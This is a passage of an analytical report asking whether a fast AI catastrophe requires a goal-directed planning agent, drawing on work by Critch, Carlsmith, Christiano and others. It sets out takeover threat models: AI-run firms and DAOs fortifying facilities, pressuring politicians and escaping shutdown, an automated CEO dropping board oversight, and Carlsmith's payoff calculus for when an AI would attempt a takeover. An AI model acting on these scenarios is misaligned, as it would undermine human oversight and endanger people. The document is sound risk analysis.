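# Whether a fast AI catastrophe requires a goal-directed agent

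## The question and the terms it turns on

In most published accounts of a sudden catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), one very capable system pursues a goal, calculates that people are in its way and acts against them. Accidents in automated systems often involve no such planning. Whether a fast AI catastrophe requires a goal-directed agent depends on how severe such accidents can become. The answer matters in practice because a safeguard built to detect a scheming AI may miss a disaster that no AI planned.

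In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. No one had planned it. In a contrasting fictional case, a laboratory builds an AI system whose goals are hostile to humanity. The system behaves well in tests, improves itself over a few weeks and conceals its aims until nobody can stop it. It then takes permanent control of the world.

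Both events are fast, but they differ in almost everything else. The fictional one has a planner, does permanent harm and leaves a machine in charge. The 2010 crash had no planner, mostly reversed itself and left the same people running the exchanges the next morning. Because these differences occur together, comparing the two events cannot show whether the planner makes the harm permanent or whether people who write such stories just include one out of habit. It helps to ask separately whether a disaster without a planner can be fast, whether it can reach catastrophic scale, and whether it can amount to a takeover. The 2010 crash suggests that it can be fast, at least if markets can recover from it. The main disagreement is about scale. The answer on takeover depends partly on how one defines the word.

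### Basic terms

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, and changes its actions when they stop leading to those outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by observable behaviour alone. Its example is a chess program that moves reliably towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, whether or not the program wants to win. That definition is a little looser than the one here because it also fits a thermostat, which holds a room to a target temperature when someone opens a window but doesn't expect any outcome.

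A system's capability is separate from whether it is goal-directed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness, and proposes building a system that is highly intelligent but lacks the other two. It is unsettled whether this can work at the highest levels of ability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says it is debated whether a sufficiently capable system must be agentic, and adds that people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems anyway.

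Current products fall along this range. A tool-like system, such as a chatbot summarising a text, returns an output on request and takes no further action. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Calling such a system an agent does not necessarily mean that it pursues a goal in the sense above.

A planner is a goal-directed agent whose plan includes the harm, either as an end or as a step towards some other end. The definition excludes side effects, so an AI-run manufacturer that uses up a region's drinking water because its production target ignores water has not planned the shortage. If it also fortifies its factories so that nobody can shut them down, it is a planner, because its plan includes defeating the people who would have prevented the shortage.

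"Fast" means that the event is complete before the people responsible can respond effectively. A crash that takes minutes can qualify, and so can an infection that spreads for weeks before anyone identifies it. An "interrupt" is an automatic halt or hard limit, such as a trading pause, that acts without waiting for the system it restrains. It may be fast enough when people are too slow.

In this report, a catastrophe is mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, as distinct from a disaster that people recover from. Other writers focus on more severe outcomes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) concentrate on human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and insist that each needs its own argument. People live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically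 kill everyone. An argument for extinction has to explain why adaptation and recovery would fail as well. A convincing case that catastrophe can happen without a planner would therefore not be enough to show that extinction can.

A few more terms describe how harm can grow without anyone directing it. In an interaction cascade, each automated system's reaction becomes the input that sets off the next. A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input, and the loop is amplifying if each pass enlarges the effect. Loop gain is the size of the effect after one pass divided by its size before. With a constant gain of 1.5, a disturbance grows to about 58 times its original size after ten passes. With a constant gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about a tenth. These figures are the same whether or not any part of the loop has a goal, and feedback can make a loudspeaker howl although no part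 of the sound system has one.

### What counts as a takeover

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines a takeover as a scenario in which AI systems "with goals" that are undesirable by human standards come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition has shaped much of the later discussion. Read literally, it rules out a takeover by systems without goals, so no evidence about crashes or outages could show whether one is possible.

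The wording settles less than it first appears to. It requires goals, but it does not require a plan to take over. In one of the stories that Clarke and Martin discuss, people hand policing, management and logistics to AI systems that pursue crude targets such as fewer reported crimes. The systems' goals gradually gain influence at the expense of human ones, and there is no identifiable point at which the change becomes irreversible. That counts as a takeover although no system need have plotted it. (It is also slow.)

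They gave a further reason in a footnote. Takeover by non-agentic AI seemed implausible to them because such systems are, by definition, worse than humans at planning for the future, and it is hard to imagine them taking control of it. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that a non-agentic system would win a contest for control, but it has much less force if humans lose control without anyone else gaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to regain it. Their definition does not mention the goals of AI systems, so people could in principle lose control to many automated systems that pursued nothing, though the route the two writers sketch, through extensive delegation and growing dependence, is gradual.

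Loss of control, a related term, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Published definitions differ on whether the systems must resist human control for the term to apply. Loss of control is best distinguished from takeover, since a system that nobody can stop may still make no important decisions.

### Three things that "no agent" can mean

The phrase causes a good deal of confusion, because people use it for events that have little in common.

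A disaster is strictly agentless if none of the AI systems involved pursues a goal. For example, two countries might wire their missile-warning systems to retaliate automatically, and one system might then malfunction. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story of this kind in which everyone dies. A fixed rule and a false alarm are enough to cause the war, even if the warning systems have no goals. The people who set up the systems had purposes, including deterrence, but they did not plan the war.

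An agentless disaster is any disaster that no system or person planned, so it can also involve systems that pursue goals, as long as none of those goals includes the harm. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes the worry that millions or billions of AI agents, each doing what its owner meant it to do, could together set off something like a flash crash, both within the financial system and outside it. Such a disaster would not be strictly agentless, because the systems would be pursuing goals, such as booking flights or buying eggs. The article warns of this outcome but gives no measured case, so it shows that the idea is coherent but not how likely it is.

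The third meaning is that there are many planners and no single one in charge. Writers on AI risk call this multipolar, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The phrase "no agent" is misleading here, because agents still do the planning. Several of Critch's stories contain such planners, although he introduces the stories as ones in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". In the fastest of his economic stories, AI-run organisations plant favourable news, build defended factories and send armed drones to put pressure on political leaders.

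Critch wanted to draw attention to the process behind the agents. He calls such a process agent-agnostic when it tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his economic stories, competitive pressure to produce plays the same role. Firms that automate less fall behind, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs to software first. He regards explanations that name the agents and explanations that name the process as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe a body, but they lead to different remedies. The remedy for the agents is to give every one of them a strong preference against marginalising people, while the remedy for the process is to reduce the pressure.

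An agent-agnostic process usually has agents in it, but they are replaceable, and removing any particular one may change nothing. Critch takes the related idea of structural risk from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. It means risk that comes from the situation actors and systems are in, with no single fault or ill intent. In his automated war scenario, the false alarm is an accident and the practice of answering threats with threats is a structural cause. Better sensors would make the false alarm less likely but would not end that practice.

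None of these headings covers a person who deliberately uses a tool-like system to cause mass death. The AI pursues no goal, but the disaster still involves an agent because the person planned the harm.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue, reasonably, that catastrophic AI risk requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm, and that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent all the mechanisms. But it is harder to show that a catastrophe doesn't require a planner, because an AI can plan without malice. For example, a system might bear nobody ill will and still seize a power grid as a planned step toward completing some innocuous task.

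### What the earlier comparisons can tell us

Clarke and Martin compared seven prominent AI takeover scenarios and found that speed, the number of systems taking over and the kind of misaligned goal were enough to tell them apart. They also listed other variables, including agency, by which they meant whether the systems have large-scale objectives in the physical world and can carry out long-term plans to reach them. All seven scenarios involved highly agentic and generally capable AI, so they did not differ in agency.

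The paper compares takeovers, and its definition of takeover already requires goals, so its seven scenarios are not independent evidence that a catastrophe requires agents. The sample has no cases without goals for comparison. For example, two of the seven are economic stories from Critch's post, in which AI-run firms come to dominate the world, but the automated wars in the same post are not on the list. No AI is deciding anything at the end of those wars, so they would not have met the definition however many people they killed.

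Clarke and Martin hint at the missing cases in their comparison. They remark that if systems never develop coherent large-scale goals, failures might take the form of "unorganized breakdowns" without any attempt to seize resources. They leave for later the question of whether non-agentic systems could cause an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued soon afterwards that less powerful AI, including systems of its own time, belongs in discussions of existential risk. That reopens part of the question, though how powerful a system is does not determine whether it pursues goals.

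Clarke and Martin call a scenario fast if AI capability jumps suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. This report uses "fast" to describe the catastrophe itself. Either kind of speed can occur without the other. Trading programs can crash a market with no advance in AI. In one of the scenarios that Clarke and Martin class as fast, the breakthrough takes months, the first year seems wonderful to most people, and humanity dies out only as water, farmland and oxygen run down. Whether that catastrophe is fast in this report's sense depends on when people could last have intervened effectively.

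The same post cites a survey that shows how researchers divided their worries at the time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, questioned 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The respondents were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for anything else. Three of the five involved misaligned AI gaining influence or control. The median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. War and misuse each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had 20%, the highest median of the six options. (The three takeover scenarios also had medians of 10% to 12.5% taken singly. Medians do not add up the way averages do.)

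An unplanned automated disaster had no obvious place among the five scenarios. The war scenario specified deliberate human actions as the immediate cause, and the misuse scenario covered only intentional misuse. Such a disaster would have gone under "other", but so would everything else the survey left out, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. The 20% therefore suggests that these researchers also feared scenarios the survey didn't name, but it is not an estimate for agentless catastrophe. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The survey also predates the wide use of language-model agents, and its value now is mostly historical. Later lists are broader. AI Impacts, a research organisation, maintains one that includes both cataclysmic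 accidents and destructive competition that AI accelerates.

The first step in assessing a particular scenario or incident is to ask what a planner would contribute to it and whether anything else could contribute the same thing. The second is to ask whether any system involved was pursuing a goal, and whether the harm would happen faster than people could respond. The third is to consider the known mechanisms, from trading programs to automated weapons. Naming the event can wait until after that.

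## What a planner contributes, and what else could supply it

A fast catastrophe has to start, grow, reach something people's lives depend on, continue while people try to stop it, and do damage they cannot undo. A capable planner could arrange all of this, but each requirement could also be met without planning.

| Requirement | What to ask | How a planner supplies it | What else could supply it |
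|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the event? | Chooses a moment when defences are weak | A fault, a false alarm, an ordinary mistake |
| Amplification | How does a small start become a large event? | Copies itself, gathers resources, recruits help | An amplifying feedback loop, or many copies of one system making the same error |
| Reach | How does it get to things people need to live? | Breaks in, or persuades someone to grant access | Existing connections, such as automatic control of power, weapons or supplies |
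| Persistence | Why don't people stop it? | Hides, defends itself, adapts to countermeasures | Speed, dependence on the system, competition that punishes whoever stops first, selection for whatever survives |
| Permanence | Why can't people recover? | Keeps control and prevents rebuilding | Deaths, and physical damage that nobody can reverse |

A reader can apply the table to a scenario by writing in what meets each requirement. If a row stays empty, the scenario doesn't explain how that requirement is met. If only a planner could fill a row, the scenario depends on having one at that point.

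The requirements trade off against one another. A single order that launches a whole arsenal needs little amplification. Speed reduces the need for persistence, since a process that finishes in four minutes only has to withstand four minutes of human response. A planner contributes most by supplying persistence, which a fast enough catastrophe hardly needs.

The 2010 Flash Crash had a trigger and plenty of amplification. It affected share prices but not food or electricity, and it soon reversed. Unplanned processes often reverse once they have used up whatever was driving them.

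A planner may contribute most by bringing the five requirements together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each requirement has a one in ten chance of being met when something goes wrong, independently of the others. All five would then be met about once in 100,000 faults. A planner doesn't have to wait for that coincidence, but an economy with a thousand such faults a day would reach 100,000 in about three months. The requirements may also be related. For example, engineers who link two systems to save time can supply amplification and reach at once. Critch borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which trouble in one part of a system passes quickly to the others, and adds that tight couplings often require further tight couplings to patch the problems they cause.

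### The case for the planner

The best argument that a fast AI catastrophe requires a planner is that many safeguards assume a hazard that does not respond to them. Suppose a chemical plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time. A random fault gets past all three about one time in a million. That estimate does not apply to a hostile planner, which can wait for a day when two barriers are down for maintenance or look for a weakness that all three share. It can also behave well while people are watching, so they see no reason to add a fourth barrier, and change its plan if they add one anyway. A leaking tank does not adapt to what people do, so once they understand the leak, their repair will usually hold.

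Selection can imitate some of this behaviour. Bacteria don't plan, but an antibiotic leaves behind the ones that resist it. Similarly, if a company withdraws the software systems whose errors it notices and keeps the rest, the remaining errors will mostly be ones it doesn't notice, even though no system has hidden anything.

Selection works only on what has already happened, and it needs repeated rounds of failure and survival. A fast catastrophe leaves time for few of them. A planner can prepare for a countermeasure that nobody has used yet, so a threat that keeps defeating new defences at the first attempt is hard to explain without one. But if the defences were already gone when the event began, years of competition may explain their absence as well as a planner would.

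### What an AI needs in order to seek power

Not every AI that can plan would become an adversary. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups the conditions necessary for an AI to "go rogue" under agency, motivation and incentives. By "going rogue" he means trying to gain or keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended.

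The agency conditions concern how the AI produces its behaviour. It must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry one out. It must also act from a plan in the case at hand, since a language model may be capable of planning without its output coming from a plan. It must be coherent enough to finish the plan rather than abandon it for some other priority. The plans it considers must include going rogue, so it must understand enough about the world to see that power is available and what it could do with it.

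The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about causing certain outcomes in the world, and does so over a long enough period. Carlsmith's reason is that power is attractive mainly as a means to a wide variety of goals. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but may not have time to do it.

The incentive conditions get most of his attention. Even an AI that wants power has to find the attempt worthwhile. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She puts her chance of getting away with it at about one half. Success would bring her $10 million and a life on the run under another name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her present job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she objects to the lying and stealing along the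 way, and how badly she wants to avoid failure. In simplified form, she steals if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is her chance of success, A is what the payout is worth to her, I is what the lying and stealing cost her, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on with her job. Say that A is 100, I is 30, F is 80 and S is 20. At even odds the left side comes to −5, so she stays honest. At odds of 95% it comes to 62.5 and she steals, although her wishes and scruples are exactly what they were. (With these invented values, the switch comes at two-thirds.)

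Carlsmith thinks that the classic argument for AI takeover relies on this effect. It assumes an AI so far ahead that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and its scruples hardly matter because it can probably find a route that doesn't violate them. Even a slight preference for power may then be enough. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could end up in this position, but a weaker AI might or might not find takeover worth attempting. He is more confident that the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, will hold by default, since companies want systems that can run a week-long project or a whole business. The time-horizon condition is the least certain of these, because many useful tasks are short.

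Each condition gives developers a place to intervene. They can try to shape what the AI wants, or make the rogue option less rewarding and less likely to succeed. But these are conditions for power-seeking, which is only one route to catastrophe. A missile-warning system that retaliates automatically could cause a catastrophe without meeting any of them. Similarly, an AI that cares only about the next ten minutes probably won't plot to take over, but it could still malfunction while connected to a power grid.

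### Processes that keep going when the agents change

Competition is a promising candidate for meeting several of the five requirements at once without a plan. It is the main example in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Robust" here means that the process recovers from disturbances. Critch illustrates this with a group of people walking to a restaurant, where someone who wanders off will take steps to rejoin the others. He points out that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to drop out.

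Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that pushes it back on course after a disturbance. In his economic stories, the loop is competitive pressure, which keeps the economy speeding up even if one firm's managers want to slow down.

This does not make the economy an agent. It does not predict outcomes, so in that respect it is more like the thermostat than the chess program. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents, because doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, commented (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the conduct of any particular firm does.

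Critch calls the network of automated companies in these stories the Production Web. In the first version, technology firms sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with one another, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies. The companies move to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities.

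In another version, the banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but the ending is the same. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. By then, a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them.

Competition makes the network grow, ties it into things people need, and puts any country that tries to leave at a disadvantage. Dependence can keep a system running even if the system does nothing to protect itself. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons why people might find it hard to take back work they had delegated to AI. There may be no comparably efficient alternative, which makes opting out a difficult coordination problem, and people may be unsure whether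 things are going well.

The story is weaker on the defences, because Critch doesn't explain who decided to fortify the facilities or why. A planner seems most likely to enter at that point. A reviewer who greatly admired the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always adopts the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. This friction matters more in a story that takes years, because it gives people time to respond.

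### Does the flash economy do without planners?

Critch also wrote a fast version. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which here are businesses run by software that finds deals and takes a cut of the profits. There are dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict how human institutions, including the stock market, will behave. Some run anonymous news sites, which leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and within six months they start building their own defended facilities. One DAO builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and many existing homeowners receive cars or yachts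 to discourage them from supporting regulation. In the second year three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

This version has more planners. Leaking a fact to weaken a company's bargaining position makes sense only because of the expected result, and so does giving away a yacht to head off regulation. The DAOs are planners too, since they fortify their territory against a war that hasn't happened, just as the manufacturer fortifies its factories against shutdown. They also appear to meet Carlsmith's agency and motivation conditions. This would not surprise Critch, who expects "multiple sources of agency" in any such story.

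Without its planners, the flash economy would still have factories that copy themselves. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. Even if every factory shut down after one day, a single one would have nearly ten million descendants in the tenth generation. Critch compares this to grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves. Such copying provides amplification without any plan. But without planners, nothing would get permission for the first factory, reassure the public or defend the site, and people could destroy the early factories unless the factories multiplied too quickly. The flash economy therefore supports the claim that a fast catastrophe doesn't need one dominant planner, but only weakly supports the stronger claim that it needs no planner at all. Critch's automated war is a better candidate for supporting the stronger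 claim.

### Objections to the Production Web

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their users want, objected in the comments under the post. Vanessa Kosoy thought the failures were ordinary misalignment, because the management software and the DAOs were not pursuing their owners' goals. Christiano made the same point, asking where the aim of benefiting shareholders disappears if every firm's AI has it. Such a firm would still automate, trade and reinvest heavily. Competition explains why it produces so much, but not why its owners never benefit. If food and oxygen ran short, the firm's AI would presumably work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

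Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He described a scenario in which nobody has to deceive anyone. An automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them. It may warn the board that its decisions will drift from their wishes, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

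Christiano was not persuaded. He thought that a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. He also doubted that competition is strong enough for Critch's argument. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, and one group reinvests 95% so that it can spend a little on human welfare. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share will have fallen by about half. (If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is closer to a third.) Critch answered that the danger comes early, when groups that care only about power could quickly outcompete the rest because their creators had failed to bargain with one another.

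Another commenter doubted that governments would do nothing, arguing that a few of them control much of the world's wealth and military force and regulate companies for far less serious reasons than extinction. The commenter added that well-aligned AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance of two or more cultures racing each other into involuntary extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. He made these estimates in 2021 and gave no calculation for them.

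Much of the disagreement may depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the software starts out only slightly misaligned and the pressure to skip the check causes most of the harm. If each one takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, the software is the main problem. Christiano seems to have found the overall course of events believable. A week after Critch's post, he published his own *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar in many ways. He and Critch differ mainly over which failure to fix.

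If Christiano is right, the automated firms are planners or close to it, because they understand where their actions lead and continue anyway. The result could instead be an agentless disaster if Critch is right, since the systems would have goals but never plan the harm. The objections also show that goal-directed agents can make a catastrophe less likely. A firm's AI that cared about its owners would notice the shortage of oxygen and try to fix it, while a loop of simple trading programs would not.

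### When people supply the planning

Carlsmith's conditions apply to the AI itself, but a person using it could meet several of them instead. A system could be superb at hacking and persuasion but make no long-term plans and have no grasp of what power would bring. An intelligence agency could use it to break into foreign governments' systems and create needs that only the agency could meet. Officers would decide when to act, when to hide and how to answer countermeasures, while the system carried out each step better than any human could. The division of work was similar with Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It had no goals, and people spent years on the planning and intelligence behind it.

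A catastrophe that doesn't require strategic planning demands less of the AI, so it could become possible earlier. How much earlier, if at all, depends on how long AI systems are highly skilled before they can plan strategically.

An obvious objection is that the agency and its software together have every property on Carlsmith's list, since the operators do the planning instead of the machine. Defenders of the argument reply that the difference still matters in practice. Laws, access controls and treaties can restrain people, whereas preventing an AI from developing dangerous aims of its own is an unsolved technical problem. People who direct an AI also have to communicate with it and move resources, which leaves evidence for investigators to find, and each person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

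That is a good reason to treat the two cases separately when choosing safeguards, but the objection still stands. The argument shows only that the AI need not be the planner, not that a catastrophe can happen without one.

The limit on human attention also matters more when events move quickly. An operation that pauses for an officer's decision at every critical moment gives the other side time to respond. To go faster, the officers would have to settle the plan in advance and let the software run. The operation could then no longer depend on them to adapt when someone fought back, so it would need another way to persist, such as speed or software that can plan for itself.

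## How to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal

A record of what a system did often doesn't show whether it was pursuing a goal. A program that sells shares because a fixed rule triggers and a program that sells in order to crash the market may place the same orders. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for telling such systems apart. An assessor can start with the easiest test, which needs only a record of the behaviour, and run experiments if the answer is still unclear.

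### Does assuming a goal help to predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it reasonable to attribute a goal to a system when doing so is useful for predicting what it will do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three "stances" he thought an observer could take. The observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physical properties (the physical stance), from how its makers designed it to work (the design stance), or by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and will act on them (the intentional stance).

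The rule "switch on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything a thermostat does, so assuming it has a goal adds nothing to the prediction. By contrast, few people could work out a strong chess program's next move from its code, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can rule out most bad moves. An assessor can describe a system both with and without a goal, write down what each description predicts, and check the predictions against behaviour that neither description was based on.

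Almost anything can pass a careless version of this test. Abel and colleagues point out that one could say a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same behaviour also fits too many goals. Even the hypothesis that a system is indifferent to everything fits whatever the system does, because if nothing matters to it, no action is a mistake. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to pick out the meaningful ones.

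### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that is harder to pass by accident: agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

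Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left only 30%. Suppose an experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left, while one that just has a habit of turning right will not. With the original odds, making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the opposite way should also make a cheese-seeking mouse switch to heading left.

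The test can also uncover goals that nobody meant a system to have. Some researchers had suggested that a content recommender would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions if it aimed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks, so if people's opinions began to respond differently to what they were shown, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. That dependence suggests that the recommender is influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

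A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually can't adapt because training has ended.

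Language-model agents are a less clear case. Their parameters usually stay fixed while they work, but they can read an error message and try something else. An assessor should therefore test the running agent rather than conclude from its fixed parameters that it cannot adapt.

### Scoring two selling programs

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

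A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so they use a family of models, one for each level of success that is possible. Each model behaves as randomly as it can while reaching its level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This way the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. With slightly simplified symbols, the score is

G = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

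where d is the choice that the system makes, s is the information it has at the time and n is the number of options. The term m(d | s) is the probability that a model gives to that choice, and ln is the natural logarithm. Σ adds up the system's choices, and E averages over how it really behaves. The score comes from whichever model predicts best.

Suppose we are testing whether two programs pursue the goal of completing a sale. Each program sells a shareholding once the share price has dropped by 2%, and can send the order to exchange A or exchange B. On any given day one exchange is open and the other is closed, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The first program always uses A. The second checks which exchange is open and uses that one.

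Guessing at random gives each option a probability of one half, and ln(1/2) is about −0.69. The best model of the second program predicts every choice with certainty, and ln(1) is 0. The program's score is therefore 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. The fixed rule completes half its sales, as random choices would, so assuming that it is trying to complete them doesn't help predict what it does, and it scores 0. A third program that finds the open exchange only 80% of the time would score 0.19.

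Suppose next that an engineer crosses the lines by mistake, so that orders for A go to B and vice versa. If the second program is only the rule "use the open exchange", every sale now fails. Its score is still 0.69, because the measure counts consistent failure as evidence of a goal just as much as consistent success. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could attach a minus sign to such cases.) The test in *Discovering Agents* does not classify this program as an agent, because it carries on as before. A program that detected the failures and switched to the "closed" exchange in response would pass. The definition of a goal-directed agent used here also requires a system to change its actions when they stop working, so a high score is a reason to run the causal test but cannot replace it.

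The score also depends heavily on which goal is tested. The fixed rule scores 0 for completing sales but 0.69 for "sending orders to A". MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any fully predictable system looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. If nobody knows what the goal might be, their method can search a whole class of possible goals, but it may still miss the right one. The method also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so an incident log is not enough. Their experiments were small and used a grid of 40 squares.

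### Two common errors

Apparent coordination is weak evidence of a plan. A hundred programs that sell within the same second may share a rule or have reacted to the same price. Damage that is exactly what an enemy would have wanted is also weak evidence, because among many accidents, a few will do such damage by chance. A better check is to change what the behaviour achieves, in a copy of the system if necessary, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

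An observer can just as easily miss a goal because the behaviour is clumsy. A language-model agent might repeat a failed command and lose track of its instructions while still pursuing a goal. A version of the selling program that finds the open exchange only 60% of the time would score 0.02 on one order, barely distinguishable from chance. Over 200 independent orders, the score would add up to about 4, making a typical record over 50 times as likely under the goal hypothesis as under random choice.

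Goals that are easy to reach can also be hard to detect. In one grid experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area and gave the system an optimal policy each time. The system's score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving around would have reached the target anyway.

### Where the boundary goes

All of these tests assume that the assessor has decided what "the system" is. Abel and colleagues use a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before judging each of these four properties, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings,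 depending on what the person is doing with it.

An assessor looking at AI systems that trade shares could draw the system's boundary in at least three places. If the boundary contains only the language model, the system is tool-like, although *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that a language model can act as a more goal-directed character when someone prompts it to. If the boundary also contains the tools and the loop that runs them, the system may pursue a sale, for example by trying another exchange when it finds one closed. If the boundary contains a thousand such agents, the system is a population whose combined selling crashes the market. The population isn't pursuing the crash, because the agents would have no reason to sell less if selling stopped causing crashes.

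These findings are compatible, and an assessor should report each one with the boundary of the system it describes. A model may have no goal even though the agent built around it has one. Each program in a group may also follow a fixed rule while an outer process, such as a company that keeps retraining the programs for profit, adapts the group.

Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds, without a formal proof, that the choice of frame is arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It describes conceptual and technical problems with the definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and difficulties with the rival approach of looking for goals in a model's internal states.

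The choice of system boundary is less arbitrary in an investigation, because the investigation's purpose narrows it. Someone deciding what to switch off needs to draw the boundary around something that can be switched off. If the harm would continue after one agent was stopped, that agent's goal does not explain why the harm persists, and the assessor should also test a larger system for a goal.

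### How AI systems fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about the mistakes that AI models make. A model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal. To tell these apart, the researchers ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

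error = bias² + variance

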